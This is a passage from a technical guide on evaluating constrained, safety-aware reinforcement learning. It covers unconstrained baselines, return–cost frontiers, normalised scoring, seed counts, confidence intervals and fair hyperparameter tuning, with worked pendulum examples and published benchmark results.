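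That calculation assumes the computing can wait until the end of an episode. If the learner plans before every action, the planning must fit within the time between actions. Bista notes that a delay of 100 milliseconds may be acceptable for a controller that reroutes network traffic every five seconds, but not for one that has to act in under a millisecond. A simulator usually pauses while the learner computes, so a planner that takes half a second per action can balance a simulated pendulum but be too slow to balance a real one. The evaluator should therefore report computing time per action separately from training time.

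## Comparing a constrained learner with unconstrained baselines

Learner A finishes with a return of 76, but its learning curve alone can't show whether that is good. Learner B, the same program without the speed limit, finishes with a return of 95 and a cost of 30. This gives an idea of the return available to a learner that ignores safety. The measured difference of 19 is the return that A gives up by staying within the budget.

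The best safe return on the pendulum is 80, so an evaluator can split A's 19-point shortfall into two parts. The limit accounts for 15 points, because no safe policy can exceed 80, and A's failure to find the best safe policy accounts for the other 4. On larger systems nobody knows the best safe return, so an evaluator can measure only the total shortfall. On Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, for example, Ji and colleagues found that PPOLag had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward. A better constrained method might recover some of that 45%, but the comparison can't show how much.

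### Removing only the constraint

The baseline should be the same algorithm with the constraint removed, because two algorithms can differ in return for reasons unrelated to safety. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and a close relative, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), each with and without an adjustable penalty on cost. On the six constrained tasks with the Point robot, constrained TRPO averaged 57% of unconstrained PPO's return, while unconstrained TRPO averaged 144%. Constrained TRPO's return was therefore about 60% lower than that of its own unconstrained version. Using PPO as the baseline would understate this loss as 43%.

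Setting a budget that no plan's predicted cost will exceed can be enough to remove the constraint from a model-based learner. This budget may need to be higher than any cost an episode can actually reach. The total cost of a pendulum episode is at most 100, but if the learner adds a penalty for model uncertainty to each step's predicted cost, as the method of Wendl and colleagues does, its predictions can exceed 100 and it will reject some plans under a budget of 100. Everything else should stay the same, including the planner, the networks, the number of steps, the exploration noise and the rule for ending episodes.

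The two learners will still gather different data. B, the unconstrained learner, swings the rod fast, so its model becomes accurate at high speeds, while A's model remains less accurate there. The comparison should include this effect, because anyone who drops the constraint also gets the extra data from fast swings.

A weak unconstrained baseline can make the return lost to a constraint look too small, or even negative. At Level 2 of CRAX's Point Goal task, Tomilin and colleagues report a return of 30.0 for unconstrained PPO and 73.3 for FOCOPS, which stayed within the budget. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have missed much better policies, and its return is a poor estimate of what a learner could achieve by ignoring safety. One possible reason for the gap is that Level 2 introduces solid obstacles, which block the robot as well as incurring a safety cost,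 so learning to avoid them may also help with the task.

### The two-by-two design

A and C are both constrained, but their returns differ by 30 at the end of training, so the constraint can't explain the difference. A and B differ only in the constraint. The fourth combination, a model-free learner with no constraint, is missing. Suppose this learner, E, finishes with a return of 70 and a total cost of 180 over its ten episodes.

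| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | B: final return 95, total cost 265 | A: final return 76, total cost 40 |
| Model-free | E: final return 70, total cost 180 | C: final return 46, total cost 40 |

The constraint lowers return by 19 with a model and by 24 without one (across the rows). The model raises return by 25 without the constraint and by 30 with it (down the columns). The model therefore also reduces the return lost to the constraint by 5.

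The difference of 6 between A and E combines a gain of 25 from the model with a loss of 19 from the constraint. An evaluator with only A and E might wrongly conclude that the model makes little difference.

The unconstrained baselines also show that a model prevents violations only if the learner uses it for that purpose. Comparing only constrained learners would not reveal this. Without a constraint, the model makes the pendulum less safe: B's total cost is 265, compared with 180 for E, because B learns to swing fast sooner.

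Published studies often leave one of the four cells empty. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, a constrained model-based method, and compares it with several other methods after 5 million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SPOWL's learned model uses the design of TD-MPC2, which is also the unconstrained baseline. The table gives final return and episode cost on three of the tasks, with PPOLag at a budget of 25.

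| Task | TD-MPC2: model-based, unconstrained | SPOWL: model-based, constrained | PPOLag: model-free, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5, cost 52.3 | 26.9, cost 1.5 | 14.5, cost 19.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4, cost 179.0 | 13.7, cost 4.8 | 2.0, cost 33.7 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4, cost 103.3 | 10.0, cost 5.4 | 3.7, cost 33.6 |

SPOWL's return is only 2% lower than TD-MPC2's on PointGoal1, but 50% lower on the more crowded PointGoal2 and 70% lower on PointButton1. A cost budget of 25 would probably reduce return by less, because SPOWL targets a cost close to zero. The constraint is also not the only difference between the two methods, since SPOWL switches between its planner and a separately trained safe policy.

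The comparison includes no unconstrained model-free learner, so the reason for PPOLag's low returns is unclear. PPO might learn these tasks slowly even without a constraint, or the constraint might reduce its returns more than it reduces those of other learners. Adding a column for plain PPO would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Other useful comparators

Comparing a constrained method with a learner that uses a fixed cost penalty shows whether the method's extra complexity is justified. In CRAX, this baseline is PPOCost, which is PPO with each step's cost subtracted from its reward. It was safe on seven of the eight tasks at Level 1, three at Level 2 and two at Level 3. At Level 1, the same penalty was far too strict on Humanoid Velocity, where the cost was 1.0 against a budget of 25, and far too lenient on Point Push, where it was 150.8. If a constrained method can't beat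 a fixed penalty tuned for the task, its main benefit is avoiding that tuning.

The most informative comparator for a pessimistic model-based learner is the same learner with its constraint applied only to the mean prediction, which isolates the effect of pessimism. Vignola and colleagues explain that existing methods typically use model uncertainty both to tighten the constraint and to reward exploration. The comparator should drop the tightening but keep the exploration reward. Otherwise it will also explore less, and any change in violations could come from either the lack of pessimism or the reduced exploration.

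When learning starts from a prior policy, the evaluator should also run that policy alone to see how much of the return and safety comes from it. For five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues report the improvement over the prior policy and the largest cost recorded during training. On a physical race car, their method finished with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within its cost limit. Relative improvements depend heavily on the starting point, so the evaluator should also report raw returns. A final return of 76 is a 90% improvement on a prior policy that scores 40, but a 27% improvement on one that scores 60.

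The last comparison is with a controller that uses the same planner as the learner but replaces the learned model with the simulator's true equations. Suppose it reaches a return of 79 on the pendulum. A's shortfall of 4 would then consist of 1 due to the planner and 3 due to the learned model. If the controller breaks the speed limit even with the true equations, the fault is in the planner or in how it handles cost, so more data won't fix it.

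A baseline with privileged information is not necessarily an upper limit on performance. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares plain PPO with a version protected by a safety oracle, which tells it which actions are safe. Plain PPO reached a final reward of 959 and violated the constraint in 4.6% of episodes, while the protected version reached 782 with no violations. The paper's own method also had no violations, and it learned faster than the protected version without using an oracle. The paper attributes the faster learning to its method's more conservative estimate of the safe region, which left less space to explore.

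### Normalised scores and a ranking rule

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Ray and colleagues divide each result by that of an unconstrained learner on the same task. Let R, C and ρ be a learner's final return, final episode cost and cost rate over training, and let R₀, C₀ and ρ₀ be the same quantities for the unconstrained reference. The scores are:

normalised return = R / R₀

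normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C₀ − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ₀

Their reference is PPO, and they average its final return and cost over the last five rounds of training to reduce noise. On the pendulum, B can serve as the reference:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised return | 76/95 = 0.80 | 1 | 46/95 = 0.48 |
| Normalised violation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
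| Normalised cost rate | 0.04/0.265 = 0.15 | 1 | 0.04/0.265 = 0.15 |

Ray and colleagues rank every learner whose final policy meets the budget above every learner whose final policy does not. Among those that meet it, one learner dominates another if, after equal amounts of training, it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. A and C therefore both rank above B, and A dominates C because it has a higher return and the same cost rate.

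A dominates C despite its unsafe third episode, because neither part of the rule applies to individual episodes. If cumulative violation replaced the cost rate, A would have 7 and C would have 0, and neither would dominate. Ray and colleagues accept that different situations require different rules.

The first part of the rule can also change the ranking abruptly. If A's final policy had a cost of 6 instead of 3, A would rank below C, even though its return would be 30 points higher and its cost only one step over the budget.

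The normalised violation can become extremely large when the unconstrained reference stays within the budget, because the denominator is then one millionth. A learner that exceeds the budget by a single step would score 1,000,000. PPO stays within the budget on CRAX's easiest Humanoid Height task, so one such result there would dominate the average for the whole suite. These scores are therefore usable only on tasks where the constraint binds. Similarly, the normalised return is usable only when the reference return is positive.

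### Results on Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues averaged these scores over Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, with three runs per task and a budget of 25. The table lists the methods from lowest to highest violation.

| Method | Normalised violation | Normalised return | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
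| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |

Later studies abbreviate PPO-Lagrangian as PPOLag. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods. This surprised Ray and colleagues because it contradicted the results in the original CPO paper, whose first author, Achiam, was also part of their team. They attributed the difference to approximation errors on tasks harder than those in the earlier tests. Their version of CPO also left out a learned failure predictor that the original had used.

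The two Lagrangian methods come close enough to zero violation to count as safe on average. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate.

PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.24 is a poor estimate of how much return the safety constraint takes away, because it averages very different results: about 0.35 for the Point robot, 0.37 for the Car robot and 0.0 for the four-legged Doggo. For Point and Car, the constraint reduced return by nearly two-thirds. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian learned almost nothing useful, although plain PPO learned to walk.

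These results are now mainly of historical interest. All five methods are model-free. Ray and colleagues tuned them by hand and warned against treating the scores as the best each method could achieve.

### How the rule picks the winner on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks at three levels, which gives 24 task-level combinations, with ten runs of each. They score each method by the number of combinations it wins. A method is safe on a combination if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest return wins.

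| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Adjustable penalty | 2 | 96% |
| FOCOPS | Limits on each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| PPOPID | Adjustable penalty with damping | 1 | 79% |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 8 | 71% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising return and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observations | 1 | 25% |
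| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |

PPOLag has the highest share of safe results, and P3O has the most wins. Among methods that are safe on at least 80% of the combinations, FOCOPS has the most wins. Each of these rankings is reasonable, and Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates.

Neither count is a good measure on its own. PPO's two wins come from tasks where its cost was within the budget anyway. One of P3O's eight wins is on the hardest version of Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot has to walk without putting four of its feet on the ground. P3O's return there was 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, so P3O won a task that no safe method had learned. PPOLag had a return of 0.0 on the same task, and the task still counts towards its 96%.

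A strict threshold also distorts the comparison, because many methods settle very close to the budget. If costs up to 25.5, half a unit over the budget, counted as safe, CRPO would have 18 safe results instead of 14 and five wins instead of three. FOCOPS would drop from six wins to five, and PPOLag would be safe on all 24 combinations. P3O would still have eight wins.

P3O looks safer when Safety Gym's scores are applied to the same data. Its average normalised violation on the eight Level 1 tasks is 0.026, the same as PPO-Lagrangian's in 2019, so it is approximately safe by the older standard. CRAX counts it as unsafe on three of the eight tasks. The results differ because Safety Gym's scores reflect the size of a violation, and P3O's violations are small, whereas CRAX's count treats a cost of 25.2 and a cost of 250 alike. P3O's average normalised return is 0.72, slightly higher than PPOLag's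 0.69.

### Budget sweeps and return–cost frontiers

A ranking at one budget may not hold at another, so an evaluator can train each learner at several budgets and plot its final return against its final cost. The upper edge of all achievable points is the return–cost frontier, where no policy can have a higher return without a higher cost. The slope of the frontier, written λ* in the discussion of regret, is the rate at which the highest achievable return rises with the budget.

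In the CRAX test, PPOLag adapted reliably to budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget lowered its return more than loosening the budget raised it. In theory, an ideal learner should show this pattern, because each extra unit of budget adds no more return than the one before. If a sweep shows the opposite pattern, the learner has probably failed to find the best policy at one of the budgets.

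A sweep of fixed penalties can also trace the frontier. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with 25 penalty weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs of each. A learner with penalty weight λ maximises return minus λ times cost. An ideal learner therefore increases cost only while each extra unit adds more than λ to return, and stops where the slope of the frontier is λ. The 25 weights thus produce a series of points from lenient to strict.

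They then compared three ways of meeting a given cost limit: the best fixed weight from the sweep, a penalty that rises in proportion to the excess cost (as in PPOLag), and a penalty adjusted by PID control (as in PPOPID). The table gives return and cost on two of the tasks.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed penalty | Proportional updates | PID updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 5.8, cost 8.5 | 6.6, cost 9.1 | 22.3, cost 27.5 |
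| PointGoal1, limit 25 | 23.8, cost 25.5 | 22.8, cost 25.5 | 24.7, cost 30.8 |
| PointCircle1, limit 10 | 43.4, cost 3.9 | 42.4, cost 9.6 | 41.3, cost 4.1 |
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | 45.2, cost 4.8 | 41.8, cost 19.9 | 46.1, cost 23.4 |

Reducing the limit from 25 to 10 lowered the return of the learner with proportional updates by about 70% on PointGoal1 but made almost no difference on PointCircle1. A limit of 25 is therefore close to a steep part of the frontier on PointGoal1 and on a flat part on PointCircle1, which testing only at 25 would not show.

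Spoor and colleagues also conclude that the best method depends on the limit. On PointCircle1, the learner with PID updates had the lowest return of the three at a limit of 10 and the highest at 25. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for a difference between the two tasks, because the gaps in return are at most 4.3 points and the standard deviation between runs is as high as 10.

On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID updates achieved more than three times the return of the alternatives but exceeded the limit, with a cost of 27.5. That was almost as high as their cost with a limit of 25, so the learner was hardly responding to the tighter limit. Plotting measured cost instead of the nominal budget makes such a failure obvious.

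Measured cost also matters when a learner leaves part of its budget unused. When Tomilin and colleagues compared PPOLag with SACLag, its off-policy counterpart, PPOLag had the higher return on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, but it used most of the budget of 25, while SACLag's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4, respectively. The two learners were at different points on the frontier between return and cost, so SACLag may be too cautious rather than worse at the tasks.

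Giving every method the same tight budget doesn't always make a comparison fair. Latyshev and colleagues also ran PPOLag with a budget of 2, which is closer to SPOWL's target, and concluded that it did worse on both return and safety than with a budget of 25. Return was no higher on any task, but the safety results were more favourable to the tighter budget than they concluded. It gave a lower final cost on four of the seven tasks and a clearly lower cost rate during training on six. However, after 5 million steps PPOLag still exceeded the budget of 2 on five of the seven tasks.

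Tracing a full frontier takes a lot of computation. Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 hours of processor time in total, and the fixed-penalty sweep accounted for 2,000 of their 2,480 training runs. A sweep takes little computation on a pendulum with ten episodes per run. On larger systems, three budgets are a reasonable minimum, because a change in slope can't be detected with only two.

### Comparisons that flatter a method

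Comparing a tuned method with untuned baselines is probably the easiest way to make the method look good. In CRAX's main results, FOCOPS performs best on the easiest version of Point Push, with a return of 64.3 compared with 26.6 for PPOLag. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered PPO's clip setting, which limits how much each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised PPOLag's return to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9, after 300 million steps instead of 500 million. A study that proposed FOCOPS as a new method and left PPOLag at its default setting would have wrongly ranked FOCOPS above PPOLag on this task.

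The unconstrained baseline needs tuning too. PPO's return on that task was 64.5 with the default setting, so the tuned PPOLag beat it while staying within the budget. PPO scored lower because nobody had tuned it, so this comparison doesn't show that the constraint improves return.

Unequal prior knowledge can have the same effect, because a learner that starts with less has to learn more from its own violations. Wendl and colleagues avoid this by starting every method from the same prior policy and using the same model-based architecture. They chose two of the three competing methods, both standard ways of handling a constraint, because practitioners would typically use them to improve an existing policy. But their main comparison has no unconstrained learner, so it shows how well each method handles the constraint but not how much the constraint reduces return.

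Giving all methods the same inputs can still favour one of them. Latyshev and colleagues gave every method numerical sensor readings instead of images, for fairness. SafeDreamer's developers had tested it on camera images, so its weak results may partly reflect the change of input. On the task with a four-legged Ant robot, SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the robot's episodes can end sooner.

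A single score that combines return and cost can hide how much the ranking depends on the weight given to cost. If the score is return minus w times cost, B beats A whenever w is below about 0.70, the same threshold as for the fixed penalty described earlier. The weight also matters in real results, such as those for CRAX's Level 1 tasks. With a weight of 1, PPOLag beats PPO on Point Goal by 9.4 to −63.8, but PPO beats PPOLag on Reacher Reach by 121.1 to 76.3, even though PPO's cost there is more than three times the budget. PPO would stay ahead on Reacher Reach at any weight below about 1.7, so an author who set the weight after seeing the results could decide which method ranks first.

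## How many runs are needed, and how to tune fairly

Each pendulum learner has run only once. If A starts again with a different seed, its networks begin with different weights and its exploration tries different torques, so its early models are wrong in different places. The accident in the third episode might happen in the second, or not at all. Saying that A is better than C is a claim about all the runs the two programs could produce, and one run of each is weak evidence for it.

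Most published comparisons use only a few runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that three to ten runs per task were typical in reinforcement learning with neural networks, and that five or fewer were common. The Safety Gym results and those of Eckel and colleagues come from three runs.

### Twenty seeds on CRAX

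Tomilin and colleagues tested how much the number of seeds matters by training each of their eight methods 20 times on every Level 1 task. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the mean final return and cost, expressed half of each interval's width as a percentage of the mean, and averaged these percentages over methods, tasks, and both measures.

The half-width of the confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, a measured return of 50 is compatible with a true mean from 30 to 70. With five, the range is 39 to 61, still too wide to separate two methods that differ by 10%.

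Tomilin and colleagues conclude that gains are small after five seeds, but this depends heavily on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The hardest tasks stayed at about 30% even with 20 seeds, because a learner occasionally fails to find a useful policy at all. (Percentages also exaggerate the uncertainty when the mean is close to zero. Spider Lift reached 382% with two seeds, and one of the methods there has a mean return of only 0.4.)

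On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. An evaluator could not have known this from the three-seed results alone. Adding seeds until the interval looks narrow is therefore a mistake, and fixing the number in advance is safer.

### Choosing the number

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of a learner's score from seed to seed and Δ the true difference between two learners. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, each learner needs about

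n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ² seeds.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to training language models with reinforcement learning. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, it takes 16 seeds to establish a gain of 5 points and 99 to establish a gain of 2 points.

If the final return on the pendulum had a standard deviation of 10 between seeds, detecting the difference of 30 between A and C would take only two seeds per learner, though two are too few to estimate the standard deviation. Detecting the difference of 2 between A and D, the learner that explores first, would take 393 seeds per learner. An evaluator who makes five comparisons with the same baseline can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by testing each at 1%, which takes about 50% more seeds.

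Pairing the runs can reduce the number of seeds needed. Both learners use the same seeds, and the evaluator analyses the difference for each seed, so a difficult set of starting positions affects both. If the runs were independent, the difference between two pendulum learners would have a standard deviation of 14.1. If pairing reduces that to 10, half as many seeds are enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate random number generators for the learner and the environment. With a shared generator, two networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values during initialization, so the learners face different starting positions even with the same seed.

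More test episodes are a poor substitute for more seeds. If a single episode's return has a standard deviation of 20 and the evaluator runs m test episodes for each of n seeds, the variance of the overall mean is

10²/n + 20²/(n × m).

With five seeds and 100 episodes each, this is 20.8. Doubling the episodes reduces it to 20.4, while doubling the seeds instead halves it to 10.4.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of noise in 60 runs on a small grid-world task, testing every saved policy three more times. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. But for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task, 76% of the variation between runs was noise from the test episodes, and detecting the same difference would have taken about a hundred seeds. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" at a fixed budget probably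 has the same weakness, particularly for methods whose cost settles close to the budget, so the measured cost is more informative.

### Intervals and averages

For a single task, the simplest 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across the n runs. The multiplier t is 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. This interval works well if the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

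The bootstrap avoids that assumption. The evaluator draws n scores at random from the n runs, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After repeating this 10,000 times, the evaluator discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the means, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval. The method is unreliable with only a few runs. With three, the chance of drawing the lowest score all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% discarded at each end, so the interval extends from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically around their true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

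To combine several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap:

1. Put every run's score on a common scale, so that tasks are comparable.
2. For each task separately, draw as many runs as there are, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the overall average from all the drawn runs.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

When such intervals were checked against 200 runs of one method on 26 video games, ten runs per game gave good intervals, but three runs per game gave intervals that were too narrow. The procedure resamples runs but not tasks, so the interval applies only to the tasks tested.

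*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends averaging scores with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. A few tasks with very high scores can dominate an ordinary mean, and the median hardly uses the size of the scores. The interquartile mean also gives narrower confidence intervals than the median for the same number of runs.

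In a small suite, however, the interquartile mean can hide failure on entire tasks. Eight tasks with ten seeds each give 80 scores, and the interquartile mean drops the lowest 20. If a method failed completely on two of the eight tasks, those 20 scores would be dropped and the mean would not show the failure. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the fraction of runs that score above each level, which would reveal the failure, and the same plot works for cost.

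### Rare disastrous runs

Trimming is reasonable for returns if the aim is to describe typical performance, but for safety the extreme runs may be the most important. Suppose nine of ten pendulum runs have a cumulative violation of 0 and the tenth has 200. The median and the interquartile mean are both 0. The ordinary mean is 20, which at least shows that something went wrong but doesn't describe any of the ten runs.

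*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 5% of runs went very badly when DQN, a standard model-free method, was tested on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no bad one. Four kinds of interval calculated from ten good runs all missed the true mean, which came from 250 runs. On another task, in a small share of DQN's runs, the agent learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. The paper argues that removing such runs only ignores the method's shortcomings, and that the interquartile mean is most useful across collections of tasks that include trivial or nearly impossible ones.

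An evaluation of safety should report the worst seed and the share of unsafe seeds, with a confidence interval for the share and a definition of "unsafe" fixed in advance. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which suit proportions close to 0 or 1, for the share of its 50 seeds that reach a certain stage of the task. When all 50 do, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. If one of ten runs is unsafe, the interval is about 2% to 40%, so ten runs can show that unsafe runs occur but not how often.

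The worst result across seeds is meaningful only alongside the number of seeds, because more runs give more chances for a bad one. With five runs, the chance that at least one comes from the worst tenth of all possible runs is 41%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 runs.

### When nothing goes wrong

A test with no unsafe episodes doesn't show that the probability of one is zero. If a fixed policy has probability p of an unsafe episode, the chance of none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is

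p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless.

| Episodes, none unsafe | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
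| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

CRAX's final evaluations use 128 episodes, so even if every episode were safe, the true rate of unsafe episodes could still be as high as one in 43. Showing that a pendulum policy is unsafe less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 tests of 100 steps each, or 300,000 steps in total, compared with the 1,000 steps the controller took to learn.

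The bound doesn't apply to C's ten safe training episodes, because they came from ten different policies. The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. If ten training runs produce ten controllers, and each passes 300 test episodes without a violation, each controller's violation rate is probably below 1%. But only ten runs tested the learning method, so as many as 26% of future runs could still produce an unsafe controller.

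### The largest recorded cost

The opposite error is to find violations that did not happen. This can happen when a paper reports the largest cost recorded during training, as Wendl and colleagues, among others, do. The largest cost is a natural check on a promise of safety in every episode, but each recorded cost is an estimate, and the largest of many estimates is usually too high by chance.

Suppose that an evaluator estimates a policy's expected cost 50 times during training, that each estimate has a standard error of 1, and that the budget is 25. If the true cost is always 24, each estimate has a 15.9% chance of exceeding 25. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

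1 − 0.841⁵⁰ ≈ 99.98%,

so a policy that is always safe will almost certainly appear to violate the constraint. If the true cost is 22, each estimate has a 0.135% chance of exceeding 25, and the chance of at least one false violation is 6.5%. On average, the highest of 50 such estimates is about 2.25 above the true cost.

This bias grows with the number of estimates, so a learner that is tested more often will look worse. Every method in a comparison should therefore have the same number of tests, with the same number of episodes in each. More episodes per test also help, but slowly. Four times as many would halve the standard error, but the policy with a true cost of 24 would still have a 68% chance of a false violation. Sixteen times as many would reduce that chance to 0.2%.

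It takes less work to retest only the saved policies that appear to exceed the budget, using fresh episodes. Another option is to use cumulative violation, which noise affects far less. For the policy with a true cost of 24, noise adds only 0.08 on average to the measured excess, or 0.3% of the budget.

Averaging the cost curves over seeds before taking the maximum is a poor solution, because the average can look safe even when some runs are unsafe, as happened in the grid worlds of Ma and colleagues.

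### One setting that reversed a ranking

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before a run, such as the size of a network or the speed of its updates. Most of CRAX's settings came from a package whose defaults suit unconstrained walking robots. Tomilin and colleagues therefore varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds for each value. A lower clip setting in PPO put PPOLag ahead of FOCOPS on Point Push, and the table of returns and costs after 300 million steps shows that it did the same for PPOPID and P3O.

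| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3, cost 24.6 | 74.7, cost 25.1 | 81.2, cost 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4, cost 25.2 | 75.3, cost 24.9 | 81.4, cost 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0, cost 25.3 | 66.7, cost 25.4 | 82.1, cost 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip setting) | 50.3, cost 24.2 | – | – |

Three seeds are few, especially on a task where that number gave false confidence, but an effect this large across three methods is unlikely to be due to chance. The best value is also the lowest tested, so a lower one might do better.

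In a separate test of 500 million steps, FOCOPS's return rose from 52.8 to 71.2 after reducing the weight that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. This closes much of the gap, so a fair comparison would have to tune both methods.

Giving every method the same value of a shared setting can also be unfair. On Point Push, raising the reward for randomness in the policy from 0.005 to 0.02 reduced FOCOPS's return from 50.3 to 29.3 but increased the other three methods' returns to between 70 and 75.

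### Tuning every method equally

A method also gains an advantage from having more settings tried. Suppose that 25 settings of a pendulum learner all have a true mean return of 76, and each measured mean has a standard error of 4. The best of the 25 will measure about 84 on average, which is higher than any safe policy can achieve. The best of five will measure about 81. An author who tried 25 settings of a new method and five of a baseline would report an improvement of about 3 even if the two methods were identical.

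Fair tuning means choosing hyperparameters with one set of seeds and measuring performance with another. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) shows how much the results on the two sets can differ. On a pendulum task, soft actor-critic tuned on a single seed by one automatic search method had an average return of −78 in tuning but −841 on fresh seeds. With three tuning seeds, the averages were −133 in tuning and −171 on fresh seeds. More tuning seeds did not always help. With five, the averages were −134 in tuning and −661 on fresh seeds.

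A fair procedure, based largely on the recommendations of Eimer and colleagues, has these steps:

1. Set aside test seeds, and if possible test tasks, before any tuning.
2. Give every method the same search budget, including the unconstrained baseline. If one method has a single hyperparameter with six values, another with two hyperparameters should get six combinations, not 36.
3. Fix the selection rule in advance, such as the highest return among settings whose cost is within the budget.
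4. Search using only the tuning seeds. If the best value lies at the end of its range, extend the range for every method.
5. Run the chosen setting on the test seeds and report only those results.
6. Publish the ranges, the search budget, the rule and both sets of seeds.

Reveron-Fonseca kept tuning strictly separate from evaluation. The evaluation excluded the three tuning seeds, and the final test used 64 new maps, which the software kept locked until the analysis plan was fixed.

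Held-out tasks are a harder test than held-out seeds because a setting must work on a system it wasn't tuned for. This test requires a reasonable number of tuning tasks. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on a random subset drawn from six tasks and tested them on all six. The conclusions varied much more when the subset had two tasks instead of three, and choosing settings with three seeds instead of 100 increased the variation further.

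Even with equal tuning budgets, a new method can have an advantage, because researchers understand their own method better than its competitors. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests testing on tasks where the baseline's own developers reported good results, since they probably tuned it well there.

### Violations during the search

Tuning a safe learner can also cause violations that never appear in the published results. Suppose A has a setting for how pessimistic it is about cost, and an evaluator tries five values with three seeds each. From least to most pessimistic, the average cumulative violation per run is 120, 40, 7, 0 and 0. The evaluator chooses the fourth value, repeats the run with fresh seeds and reports no violations, although the search caused a total violation of 3 × (120 + 40 + 7) = 501.

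Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should cover all of the learner's experience, not only separate tests. They were discussing a single training run, but the argument also applies to the hyperparameter search if someone would have to repeat that search on the physical machine. The CRAX tables list 11 combinations of shared settings for PPOLag. With three seeds each, that is 33 runs and 9.9 billion steps per task. The tables give the cost of each combination but not the total violations over the search. An evaluator can calculate that total from the tuning logs and report it next to the violations of the final runs.

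The search matters less if a method is safe at almost any setting. On Point Goal and Point Push, the final costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS were within about 1.5 of the budget of 25 for all but one combination of the shared settings. PPOSauté was much more sensitive. On Point Goal, raising its discount factor for the remaining budget from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced its final cost from 93.6 to 0.2, but also reduced its return from 34.6 to −0.6. Anyone using PPOSauté on a real robot would have to find a value between these without knowing in advance which values were dangerous.

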